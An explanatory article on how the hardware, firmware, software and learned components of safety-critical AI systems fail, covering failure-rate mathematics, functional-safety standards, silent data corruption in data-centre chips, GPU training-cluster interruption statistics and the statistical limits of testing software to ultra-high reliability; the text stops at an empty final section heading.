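# Hardware and software reliability in safety-critical AI systems

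## The parts of an AI system that can fail, and how reliability is measured

A computer system is safety-critical if its incorrect behaviour can injure people or damage property or the environment. Brake controllers, flight computers and reactor protection systems have been in this category for decades. Some safety-critical systems now contain a component that engineers trained on data instead of writing by hand. This component is usually a neural network, which consists of a large set of numbers called weights. A chip combines the weights with an input, such as a camera image, to produce an output, such as the position of a pedestrian.

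Two older disciplines, dependability research and functional safety, deal with the reliability of safety-critical AI systems. Dependability research provides the vocabulary and the statistics. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the terms, building on the work of a joint committee that first met in 1980. Functional safety covers the part of safety that depends on electronics and programs working correctly. It underlies most of the industrial standards and provides the targets.

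Suppose a car's driving computer runs a neural network on its chip, and a program uses the network's output to decide when to brake. An engineer who has to say which part is most likely to cause a crash needs a list of the parts and a scale on which to compare them. The list is fairly easy to draw up, but the scale exists for only some of the parts.

### From silicon to specification

The lowest layer is the silicon, whose transistors store and combine bits. A neutron from a cosmic-ray shower can strike a memory cell and turn a stored 0 into a 1, which engineers call a bit flip. A flip in one pixel of a camera image hardly matters, but a flip in the leading digits of a weight can turn a small number into an enormous one, and the network's output may be nonsense. A worn circuit can get the same multiplication wrong repeatedly. Chips also leave the factory with design mistakes, which manufacturers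 list as "errata" in updates to the chip's documentation. As Avižienis and colleagues point out, manufacturers typically keep finding new errata for as long as the processor is in use.

Firmware, the layer above the silicon, consists of small programs stored in the device that start the chip and set up its clocks, memory and sensors. Firmware failures often look like broken hardware. For example, a camera may stop sending images, or the computer may restart while the vehicle is travelling at motorway speed.

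The operating system divides processor time and memory among programs. Its most troublesome failure in a car is delay, because a correct brake command is of little use if it arrives half a second late. The compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the chip, can introduce errors into a correct program, and nobody will find them by reading the source code.

The application code contains the braking logic. Its failures come from missing cases, wrong units or reversed signs, and they happen again whenever the same situation occurs.

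A network's learned weights can make it overlook a pedestrian even when every chip and program beneath it works as designed. There is no faulty line of code to correct, because the cause lies in the weights and the data used to train them. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, warns that a model will be incorrect if its training data miss important cases. It also warns that repeatedly reinforcing common observations during training can steer a model away from rare ones that are just as real.

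The last part that can fail is the specification, the written statement of what the system must do. If it doesn't account for people walking on a motorway, a car can meet every requirement and still hit one of them. Avižienis and colleagues call such an omission a specification fault and acknowledge that people may recognise it only from its consequences. People can then disagree about whether the system failed at all.

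### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability researchers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that people use almost interchangeably in everyday language. A fault is the cause, such as a defect, a particle strike or a programmer's mistake. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure is wrong behaviour that someone outside the system can observe.

A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and an error can disappear before it does any harm. In the driving computer, the particle strike is the fault and the flipped bit in a weight is the error. If the network then misses a pedestrian, the network has failed. That failure is an external fault for the braking program, which depends on the network. It causes an error in the braking program, which registers no obstacle ahead, and the car does not brake. The same event can therefore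 be a failure or a fault, depending on where the engineer draws the boundary of the system.

*Reliability*, Jones's Cambridge lecture on computer architecture, follows a flipped bit through the same chain. The flip is harmless if new data replace the bit before anything reads it. If something does read it, extra check bits may allow the hardware to repair the value, or only to detect that it is wrong, in which case the computer can stop or raise an alarm. Without such protection, the flip matters only if it affects the program's output. The result is then silent data corruption, a wrong answer with no warning. For a safety engineer this is the worst outcome, because nothing triggers a response from the rest of the car.

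### Random faults and design faults

The particle strike is a random fault, a physical event that affects one device at an unpredictable time. An identical computer in the next car keeps working normally. A missing case in the braking program is a design fault. It is present in every car that carries the program, and replacing the computer with a new one of the same type does not remove it. The standards' term for the resulting failure is "systematic". IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has a definition that ISO/IEC repeat: a systematic failure has a deterministic link to its cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation can eliminate it.

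Hardware can have both random faults and design faults, such as chip errata. Software has no random faults of its own, because a program does not wear out. If a particle alters a stored instruction, the fault is in the memory. Flaws in learned weights are also design faults, and every car that uses the same weights has the same flaws.

Hardware and software faults can be hard to tell apart from outside. Ganssle (2002), in *Is Hardware Reliable*, recalls the Mars Pathfinder lander, whose software crashed repeatedly during its mission. A watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when it stops responding, saved the mission. The developers had seen the crash twice before launch but could not reproduce it and put it down to a glitch. The actual cause was priority inversion, a design fault in which an urgent task has to wait for a less urgent one that holds something it needs. Avižienis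 and colleagues observe that most design faults remaining in large programs are similarly elusive, because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Their symptoms are so similar to those of a passing physical disturbance that Avižienis and colleagues classify both as "intermittent faults".

### Failure rates and the exponential formula

Engineers measure random faults by the failure rate, written λ (lambda), which is the average number of failures per device per hour of operation. This rate is tiny for electronics, so the industry counts in FIT ("failures in time"). One FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. A billion device-hours can mean one chip running for 114,000 years or a million chips running for six weeks, and only the second can be observed in practice.

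Reliability has a precise meaning here. Krishnan (2003), in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, defines it as the probability that a system survives throughout the period from 0 to t. Suppose that the failure rate stays constant, so that a device which has already run for five years is no likelier to fail in the next hour than a new one. In each short interval dt, a fraction λ·dt of the surviving devices then fails. This gives the equation dR/dt = −λR, and its solution is

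R(t) = exp(−λt).

For example, a chip with a rate of 1,000 FIT has one failure per million hours on average, so λ = 0.000001 per hour. In a car that drives for 10,000 hours, or about two hours a day for fourteen years, λt = 0.01. The chip's chance of survival is exp(−0.01) = 0.990, so the chance of at least one failure is about 1%. When λt is small, it nearly equals the chance of failure. At 100,000 FIT, λt would give a 100% chance of failure, but the formula gives 63%, because some devices fail more than once while others never fail.

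The mean time to failure is 1/λ, here a million hours or 114 years, but no chip will last that long. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which holds only in the middle of a chip's life, after manufacturing defects have caused early failures and before wear sets in.

When a system needs all of its independent parts to work, their failure rates add up. Twenty components at 50 FIT each make a computer of 1,000 FIT, so each part can have only a small share of the failure rate allowed for the whole system. But many physical faults never become failures. Jones describes a correction for this, the architectural vulnerability factor, which is the fraction of a component's bits that the program needs for a correct result, averaged over all clock cycles. If on average 200 bits of a 1,000-bit store matter, the factor is 20%, and 1,000 FIT of bit flips become roughly 200 FIT of possible wrong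 results.

Errors that are rare in one device can be frequent across a large fleet. In 2001 Intel estimated that the average user of its McKinley processor would see fewer than one bit flip per thousand years in the chip's largest cache, a fast memory next to the processing circuits. Ganssle calculated that, at this rate, a million products would have up to 1,000 flips a year.

None of this applies easily to design faults. The formula works only for failures that happen by chance, regardless of what the computer is doing. A missing case in the braking program causes a failure only when the car meets one particular situation, and then it does so every time. An engineer can still count software failures per hour for a given pattern of use, but the rate changes with the roads, the weather and software updates, and testing cannot measure very low rates.

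### What the standards demand

The safety standards reflect this difference. According to ISO/IEC, functional safety concentrated on random hardware failures when safety functions consisted only of hardware. As software took over those functions, attention moved to the systematic failures that people introduce during design and development. The standards did not add a separate numerical measure for systematic failures.

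ISO 26262, the version of IEC 61508 for road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. At grade D, the target for random hardware failures that would defeat a safety goal, such as "brake when the driver demands it", is a rate below 10 FIT (10 failures per billion hours). At 10 FIT, a car driven for 10,000 hours has a 0.01% chance of such a failure, so a fleet of a million cars would have about 100 over its lifetime.

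Civil aviation has a stricter target, usually about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is 1 FIT. Lecture notes from the University of Pisa, *Dependability foundations*, cite the same figure, 10⁻⁹, as a design target in avionics.

IEC 61508 regulates how software is developed rather than assigning it a failure rate. It covers how people write requirements, review designs, test, document and handle changes, and it requires stricter techniques for more dangerous functions. BSI, the British standards body, published a draft of the software part for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The draft applies these rules to operating systems and firmware as well as application code, and sets requirements for tools such as compilers. This approach is reasonable because there is no physical process from which to calculate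 a rate of programming mistakes. But an engineer cannot combine a hardware budget in FIT with evidence of good software practice to get one figure for the car.

A correctness proof is stronger evidence than good practice. It is a mathematical proof that software meets a written specification on a stated model of the machine, and a computer program checks each step. The proof covers every possible input, but only for hardware that behaves as the model assumes.

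### AI components in the standards

Learned components fit this scheme badly. The development rules for software assume that engineers specify what each part should do before building it, but data determine much of what a neural network does. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, notes that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it. The report offers guidance instead of requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing standards apply to it. Class I can follow the standards as they stand, class II needs additional methods, and for class III no adequate set of methods is known. The report also warns against models that continue to learn in service, because their behaviour drifts from what the engineers tested.

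TR 5469 is still a current ISO/IEC document, but a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is developing its successor, the TS 22440 series. According to DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, the first part will contain requirements for use alongside the existing safety standards. The series is not finished, and the comment period on the ISO/IEC committee draft of the third part, a collection of examples, ended only in April 2026.

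IEC 61508 is also being revised; the current edition dates from 2010. IEC registered the final draft of a new software part in June 2026, and one catalogue lists 13 November as the closing date for IEC's vote. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the new edition in early 2027. The draft of the general part on BSI's site applies the standard to class I algorithms and, in combination with TS 22440, to class II algorithms, but makes no comparable provision for class III. A note adds that safety integrity levels, the standard's grades of strictness, can apply to the hardware that runs algorithms of any class, so a chip can have a numerical target even if the network running on it has none.

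Cars have a separate document, ISO's PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 26262 to AI components that malfunction. It also extends ISO 21448, which covers functions that are unsafe even though nothing has broken, for instance because a sensor or an algorithm is not good enough for the situation. ISO's summary of the scope lists three sources of danger: random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", such as the overlooked pedestrian. PAS 8800 states that the range of applications and the pace of development rule out detailed requirements, so each manufacturer has to construct its own argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026.

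Manufacturers usually measure their networks' error rates per image, not per hour. If a network misclassifies one image in a thousand and the camera delivers 30 images a second, the network produces 108 wrong outputs an hour. That is about 10¹¹ FIT, some ten billion times the strictest automotive target for hardware. The comparison is unfair to the network because a misclassified image is an error that need not cause the car to fail. A program that follows objects from one image to the next can bridge a gap of a thirtieth of a second. But consecutive images look almost the same, so a network that misses a pedestrian once may well miss the same pedestrian for several seconds. How many of the 108 errors become failures depends on how they cluster, which accuracy on a set of separate test images doesn't measure.

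## How hardware fails, and how often

Several very different physical processes contribute to a chip's failure rate. A particle strike can cause an error without damaging the chip, while a broken connection permanently ruins part of it. Engineers call a fault transient if it happens once and disappears, intermittent if it comes and goes with conditions such as temperature, and permanent if it stays until somebody replaces the part. Repeating a calculation is enough after a transient fault, but a chip with a permanent fault may give the same wrong answer again.

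### Four physical causes

*Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) recounts that engineers first attributed unexplained bit flips in memory to alpha particles from impurities in the chip's packaging. Neutrons from cosmic rays also flip bits. A neutron hits an atom in the silicon, the fragments knock electrons loose, and a nearby memory cell collects enough charge to change its value. The fault is transient because the cell works normally again as soon as a program writes to it. Large memories usually have an error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware repair or at least report a flip. Much of the logic that does the calculating has no such protection, so a strike there may go unnoticed.

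Chips also wear out slowly. Over years, charge builds up in a transistor's insulating layer and makes the transistor switch more slowly. Electric current also gradually moves metal atoms along the thinnest wires until a gap opens. A worn circuit often starts with intermittent errors, such as errors that occur only when the chip is hot, and ends with a permanent fault. The hardware reports the early errors only if the circuit has its own checker.

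Some chips are defective from the start. The factory runs test patterns through every chip and discards those that give wrong outputs, but it has little time for each one. A chip can pass if its defect affects only a particular instruction with particular numbers, and engineers call such a chip a test escape. The fault is permanent, but it looks intermittent to the user because most calculations don't trigger it. It is also usually silent, because the chip has no independent way to check its results.

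The fourth cause is a circuit that is only just fast enough. A processor running at 3 GHz has a clock cycle of 333 picoseconds, and each signal must reach its destination before the cycle ends. A signal that takes 325 picoseconds arrives in time. If a dip in the supply voltage slows the transistors by 3%, the same signal takes 335 picoseconds and the circuit stores an old or meaningless value. The next calculation, at normal voltage, is correct. These faults are intermittent and give no warning. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang et al., 2026) reports that researchers at Intel, Auburn University and the University of Athens identified marginal timing as the major source of silent data corruption in ordinary processors.

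Different causes can produce the same failure. Wear can make a circuit too slow to meet its timing limit, and a small manufacturing defect can do the same on the first day. Field records therefore seldom show which process was responsible, and engineers have sometimes guessed wrong. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder et al., 2009) analysed memory errors in Google's servers over two and a half years. More than 8% of the memory modules had an error in a given year, far more than earlier estimates, and the evidence suggested that the main cause was permanent faults rather than particle strikes.

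### Processors that miscalculate

In 2021, two reports from operators of very large data centres changed how engineers thought about silent corruption. Engineers had long worried about it mainly in memory and assumed that a processor that ran at all would calculate correctly.

*Cores that don't count*, by Hochschild and colleagues at Google, describes "mercurial" cores. These are cores (the independent calculating units on a processor chip) that occasionally gave wrong results while their neighbours on the same chip worked normally. One encrypted data incorrectly but reversed its own mistake when decrypting, so a test on that core alone found nothing wrong. Any other machine that tried to read the data got gibberish. Google's engineers found a few such cores per several thousand machines, but this is a rough impression, not a measured rate, because they mostly started from incidents in production.

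The second report came from Facebook, now Meta, whose engineers had been investigating the problem since 2018. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues traced one case from the application down to the chip. A program that decompressed files was losing some of them. Before writing a file, the program calculated its size, and on one core the calculation sometimes gave zero, so the program treated the file as empty. For example, the core gave the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, but it calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. No error appeared in any hardware log. The company then ran a library of test calculations across hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with faults of this kind.

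Alibaba's study is the best of the early measurements because it clearly reports how many processors were tested. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested more than a million processors and found that 3.61 in every 10,000, or about one in 2,800, corrupted data. Some faults appeared much more often as the temperature rose, which is consistent with marginal timing.

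Meta has since put the figure for modern accelerators, the chips that do most AI calculations, at about one fault per thousand devices. According to a summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of industry case studies, Meta compared this figure with soft errors from cosmic rays, which historically affected about one device in a million. The comparison needs care because neither number includes a period of time. A particle strike is a single event, whereas a defective chip can produce thousands of wrong results before anyone removes it. One in a thousand is therefore a share of the fleet, and converting it to FIT requires knowing how often each bad chip miscalculates and when the fault began.

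All these counts are also minimums, because a test finds only the defects it triggers. Alibaba's lower figure may reflect better processors or less thorough tests. But the companies' estimates are within a factor of about three of each other despite different machines and methods, so "roughly one in a thousand" is a fair summary for commodity hardware in large fleets.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report from Google that defective chips escape manufacturing tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow, across every type of computing chip in data centres. Their first proposal is to diagnose defective chips quickly from the misbehaviour of the whole system, since without such diagnoses nobody can explain why so many pass the tests.

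If a million cars each had one processor of this quality, about 1,000 of them would have a defective one. That is ten times the number of dangerous failures that the strictest automotive target allows for a fleet of that size over its lifetime. Many of the defects would never affect braking, and carmakers buy chips that go through additional tests and often have built-in checks. Still, based on these figures, a carmaker has good reason not to assume that an unmodified data-centre chip will either work correctly or visibly stop.

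### Failures in AI training clusters

Companies train large AI models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of accelerator. The GPUs work together on one calculation, so if one stops, the whole job usually stops and goes back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Failures are therefore expensive, and companies keep count of them.

The most detailed public count of failures in a single job comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs in 2024. The job had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 and the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 72, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. (The published breakdown gives the 148 as 30.1%, but 148 of 419 is 35%.) Lockwood, who keeps public notes on the reliability of large computers,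 lists 54 interruptions from software bugs and 35 from network switches and cables.

The whole run took about 21 million GPU-hours, and GPUs and their memory caused 220 interruptions. That is one per 97,000 GPU-hours, or about 10,000 FIT. This rate is a thousand times the strictest automotive target of 10 FIT, but the target counts only failures that violate a safety goal. A GPU crash is detectable, so a well-designed car can respond by handing control to a backup or stopping.

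Tung and colleagues note that silent corruption accounted for only 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions, or about six events. Over the whole run, that is a rate of about 280 FIT. This rate is also a minimum, because silent corruption interrupts a job only if someone notices it. Google's developers reported that such events occurred every week or two while they were training their Gemini models.

Published accounts differ on how much of the trouble in the Llama 3 run came from hardware. Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines*, attributes about 78% to confirmed and suspected hardware causes. Meta (2025) says "over 66%" and lists memory, processing circuits and network switches among the causes. The figures probably differ partly because the accounts define hardware differently, and the difficulty of diagnosis may also contribute. Vashishtha,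 a release engineer, explains that a poor cable can look like a hanging program, and a dip in power can look like a failing chip. During one firmware update he ran, an automatic check halted the rollout because too many machines were restarting badly. The machines had already been stuck for hours on a known hardware fault, and the restart only made it visible.

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied a smaller system for much longer, analysing two and a half years of error logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,056 GPUs. The logs covered 11.7 million GPU-hours on both H100s and the older A100s. An H100 had memory errors 3.2 times as often as an A100, but its other critical components were considerably more reliable. Part of the increase in memory errors arose because the H100s had more memory in which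 errors could occur. The study relies on errors that the hardware reported, so it cannot measure silent corruption.

Many of the failures that stop a cluster start outside the accelerator. *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* covers eleven months of operation on two Meta clusters with about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs. Lockwood's notes on the paper list network links and file system connections among the leading causes of failure, along with GPU memory and the connections between the GPUs and the rest of the server.

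### The Prometheus cluster

ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports from Meta's account that interruptions at Meta's Prometheus cluster fell within a year from about 1,000 a day for every 8,000 accelerators to about 11. Meta is still building the cluster, in New Albany, Ohio. It already has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and Meta plans about a million.

Eight thousand accelerators run for 192,000 accelerator-hours a day. With 1,000 interruptions a day, each accelerator averages 192 hours, or 8 days, between interruptions. With 11 a day, the average is about 17,500 hours, or two years. Meta's own post, *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), gives higher figures, with a mean of about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions during the training of the company's Muse Wonder models and more than 54,000 after further changes. The table converts all the figures to the same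 units.

| | Interruptions a day per 8,000 accelerators | Accelerator-hours between interruptions | Time per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run, 2024 | 3.8 | 51,000 | 5.8 years |
| Prometheus at the start | 1,000 | 192 | 8 days |
| Prometheus a year later | 11 | 17,500 | 2 years |
| Muse Wonder training | 4.1 | 47,000 | 5.4 years |
| After further fixes, 2026 | 3.6 | 54,000 | 6.2 years |
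| Meta's target | 2 | 96,000 | 11 years |

The figure of 11 a day does not fit the 47,000 hours, which would mean about four a day. The two may describe different dates, or Meta may have counted different jobs. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) uses a planning figure of 20,000 hours between failures for a tray with two GPUs. That is 40,000 GPU-hours, which is closer to the 47,000.

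An interruption is almost any disturbance that forces a job to stop and return to a checkpoint. Software errors, network problems and wrong settings all count, so none of the rows in the table is a failure rate for the accelerator itself. The speed of the improvement also suggests that the chips caused only a small part of the early trouble. Chips do not become a hundred times more durable in a year, but engineers can correct firmware, tighten connections and remove weak parts in that time.

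Connections between GPUs were a particular problem. Prometheus joins 72 GPUs so closely that they act as one large accelerator, whereas Meta's H100 systems joined eight. Each group has 5,184 signal links, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*. A slight loss of signal quality on one link can force the hardware to re-establish the connection. ServerNews reports that Meta dealt with this through constant monitoring and stress tests before the machines entered service. Meta also keeps eight GPUs in each group idle as spares. These shorten recovery after a fault but don't prevent the interruption, so they cannot explain most of the fall in interruptions.

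Meta's older H100 cluster, shown in the Llama 3 row, went about 51,000 GPU-hours between unexpected interruptions in 2024, nearly the same as the newest figure for Prometheus. The year of repairs brought Prometheus, a much more complicated machine, back to the reliability of its predecessor. At 54,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, a single job on a million GPUs would still stop about every three minutes.

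### What a faulty GPU does to its results

Field data show how often GPUs fail but reveal little about the wrong numbers a defective GPU produces. Tung and colleagues studied those errors by simulating faults. They needed a description of a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates, so access to the manufacturer's design was important, and most of them worked at NVIDIA.

Researchers chose a wire in a simulated chip, fixed it permanently at 0 or 1, and ran a small program on the chip. They then compared the output memory with that of a fault-free run. They repeated this for many wires and for 63 test programs, which mostly added and multiplied numbers or matrices. The runs took more than three million hours of simulator time. About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption, and 28,000 ended in a detected error or a program that hung.

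Engineers often check for corruption by looking for two special values, infinity and "not a number". In the simulation, these made up only 1.01% of the roughly 600 million corrupted values, so such a check would miss most of the corruption. Just over half of the corrupted values were zeros, and nearly all the rest were ordinary but incorrect numbers. The bits that set a number's magnitude also flipped less often than other bits, so many of the incorrect numbers would look plausible. How much they disturb a neural network depends on their size and position.

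The extent of the damage depended heavily on where the fault was. A fault in the circuits that add and multiply usually corrupted a small part of the output. A fault in the control circuits, which distribute work across the chip, often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a processing block's output and tended to leave zeros, because the calculation had never taken place. The errors also formed regular patterns, because a GPU processes data in groups of 32 and a defective circuit that serves one position in a group damages the same position in the next group.

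Researchers commonly study hardware faults by flipping one random bit and observing the effect. This is reasonable for ordinary processors, since 72–98% of the corrupted values in Alibaba's study had a single flipped bit. In the GPU simulation, single-bit flips never made up more than 40% of bit-flip errors, even without counting values that became zero. Experiments with random single flips therefore miss many of the errors a defective GPU produces.

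The simulation also has limits. A wire fixed at 0 or 1 represents a broken connection well, but not a circuit that is slightly too slow, which may be the more common fault. Tung and colleagues argue that both types of error travel through the same circuits and so have similar effects. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They also removed wires that a test program could not reach, in one case reducing 6,925 candidates to 1,507, and used only two of the GPU's many processing blocks. The split between silent and detected errors therefore does not predict how real chips behave, though the evidence on the form of the errors is stronger.

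### Design faults in chips

All the faults described so far affect individual chips, but a design fault is in every copy, which can mean millions of chips. Design faults arise in chips much as they do in programs. Designers write a chip's logic as text in a hardware description language such as Verilog, and a synthesis program, the counterpart of a compiler, translates the text into logic gates. A designer can forget a case in a condition or enter a wrong value in a table or constant.

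The best-known example is the division bug in Intel's Pentium processor. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, noticed that his calculations with prime numbers did not agree and traced the discrepancy to the chip. The Pentium divided one digit at a time, as in long division, and looked up each digit of the answer in a table using the leading bits of the divisor and the current remainder. Five entries in the table held 0 instead of 2 because, according to Intel, a script that transferred the table into the chip design had left them out.

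Most divisions never used the five entries. When one did, the answer could be wrong from the fifth significant digit onwards. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. Every affected chip gave this wrong answer every time, without any error signal.

Intel estimated that its flawed Pentium chip would get one in nine billion random divisions wrong, so a typical spreadsheet user would encounter an error once every 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers with the chip, estimated that some users would encounter one every 24 days, because the numbers in real spreadsheets are not random and people may do many more divisions than Intel assumed. Intel eventually offered to replace the chips and recorded a cost of $475 million.

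Intel's lists of errata for its modern processors can contain more than a hundred entries, each describing the conditions that trigger the fault, its possible effect and any workaround. Many entries are marked "no fix". The manufacturer can avoid some faults by changing the microcode, a layer of small programs inside the processor, and software developers can avoid others by not using certain sequences of instructions. Correcting the circuit itself requires a new version of the chip and doesn't fix chips already in use. A safety engineer therefore has to read the list for the exact version of the chip and check it again whenever the manufacturer adds to it.

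The Pentium bug gave manufacturers a strong reason to prove their arithmetic circuits correct. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the cases, because two 64-bit numbers have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible combinations, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Arithmetic is also unusually well suited to proof because its specification is short. The IEEE 754 floating-point standard requires the result of a division to equal the exact mathematical answer, rounded by a stated rule.

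In 1995, Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann used a proof checker called ACL2 to verify the division method of the K5, a processor from Intel's competitor AMD, before it went on sale. Russinoff later applied the same approach to the arithmetic of AMD's Athlon and found design mistakes that AMD's simulations had missed.

Intel eventually replaced part of its processor testing with formal proof. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola et al., 2009) describes this work on the part of the processor that carries out basic operations. The team relied mainly on symbolic simulation, which runs the circuit with variables instead of specific numbers, so that one run covers a huge set of inputs. They stopped using conventional tests to measure coverage of this part. The work took about twenty person-years, and the team judged it competitive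 with testing.

The proofs covered the component with the clearest specification, while much of the rest of the processor was checked by simulation and testing. They also apply to the design, not to individual chips. A divider whose design has been proved correct can still leave the factory with a broken wire or become too slow after five years of use.

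## How software fails, and how its record compares with hardware's

A program does not wear out, but it can crash after years of normal operation, and the crash may look as random as one caused by a particle strike.

### Permanent faults and unpredictable failures

A software fault is in the program from the start, but the input that triggers it may arrive at any time. If a car's braking program fails only when a stationary lorry comes into view just as the car leaves a tunnel, the car may drive for years before this happens.

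Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), turned this into a formula. Suppose the program receives K inputs an hour, and each has the same small probability p of triggering a failure. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is then very nearly

1 − exp(−Kpt).

This is the formula for a chip with a constant failure rate λ = Kp. The rate applies only while the pattern of use stays the same, because p rises if the car moves to a region with more tunnels.

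Some engineers consider the term "software reliability" meaningless, because a program always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. Yiannis Papadopoulos answered them in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a 2015 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers. He argued that anyone who knew everything about a die and how it was thrown could calculate the result, but people still use probabilities for dice because they lack that knowledge. The comparison is fair, except that throws of a die are all much alike, while the inputs a program receives in service may be quite unlike those used to test it.

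Timing makes some faults especially hard to find. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, called faults that appear on every attempt "Bohrbugs", after Niels Bohr's solid model of the atom. He called faults that disappear when a programmer looks for them "Heisenbugs", after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. A Heisenbug may appear only when two tasks change the same data at the same instant. Gray suspected that most faults in mature software are Heisenbugs, because testing has removed the Bohrbugs. If he was right, a program that fails will usually succeed if it restarts and tries again.

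David Haworth, an engineer who took part in the 2015 exchange, described a fault of this sort. A program had set up a memory connection with too short a pause, so one device was sometimes still sending data when the processor fetched its next instruction, which corrupted the instruction. The failure was perfectly repeatable in any one version of the program, but a small change elsewhere in the code moved it to a different place.

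### What testing can prove

Testing can measure a program's failure rate as long as failures are fairly common. The difficulty begins when they are so rare that the test ends without one. Suppose a program runs for T hours under realistic conditions and never fails. If its true failure rate is λ, the chance of such a clean run is exp(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λT reaches 3, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. The engineer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that

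λ is less than 3/T.

A thousand hours without failure thus support a rate of no more than 0.003 failures an hour, or one every 333 hours. To support the aviation target of one failure per billion hours, the program must run for 3 billion hours without failing. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Correcting the fault also creates, strictly speaking, a different program from the one tested.

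The target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system that fails at the target rate still has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many such systems.

Butler and Finelli calculated that a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, would require an even longer test. At that failure rate, one machine would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies of the system on test, the average wait would still be 114 years.

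Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could shorten the test by extrapolating from a program's improvement as people remove its faults, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program gave wrong answers to 98% of inputs after the first correction, but to fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault. For the other programs, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

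Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so each remaining fault takes longer to appear and removing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures in testing of a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

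Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough. An emergency shutdown system that acts only when something else has gone wrong may come close to that rate, but a driving computer whose camera delivers 30 images a second is far above it.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit with Bayesian statistics, which combine an observer's prior beliefs with the test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for T hours without failure has a T/(T + t) chance of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. A stronger claim requires evidence from outside the test, such as the record of the development method. But even if a method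 has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next system will fall short.

Some complex software has been extremely reliable, as statistics from many copies in long use confirm, and neither paper shows that such software is bad. The limit applies to what anyone can know before release, and it has moved since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that cheap computers let engineers simulate far more testing. They added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

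Requirements had become stricter in the meantime. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a probability of failure of at most one in 10 million each time it had to act. The limit for a newer reactor design was one in a billion. The standards offer little help in showing that a system meets such limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest grade but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

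### The driving-miles calculation

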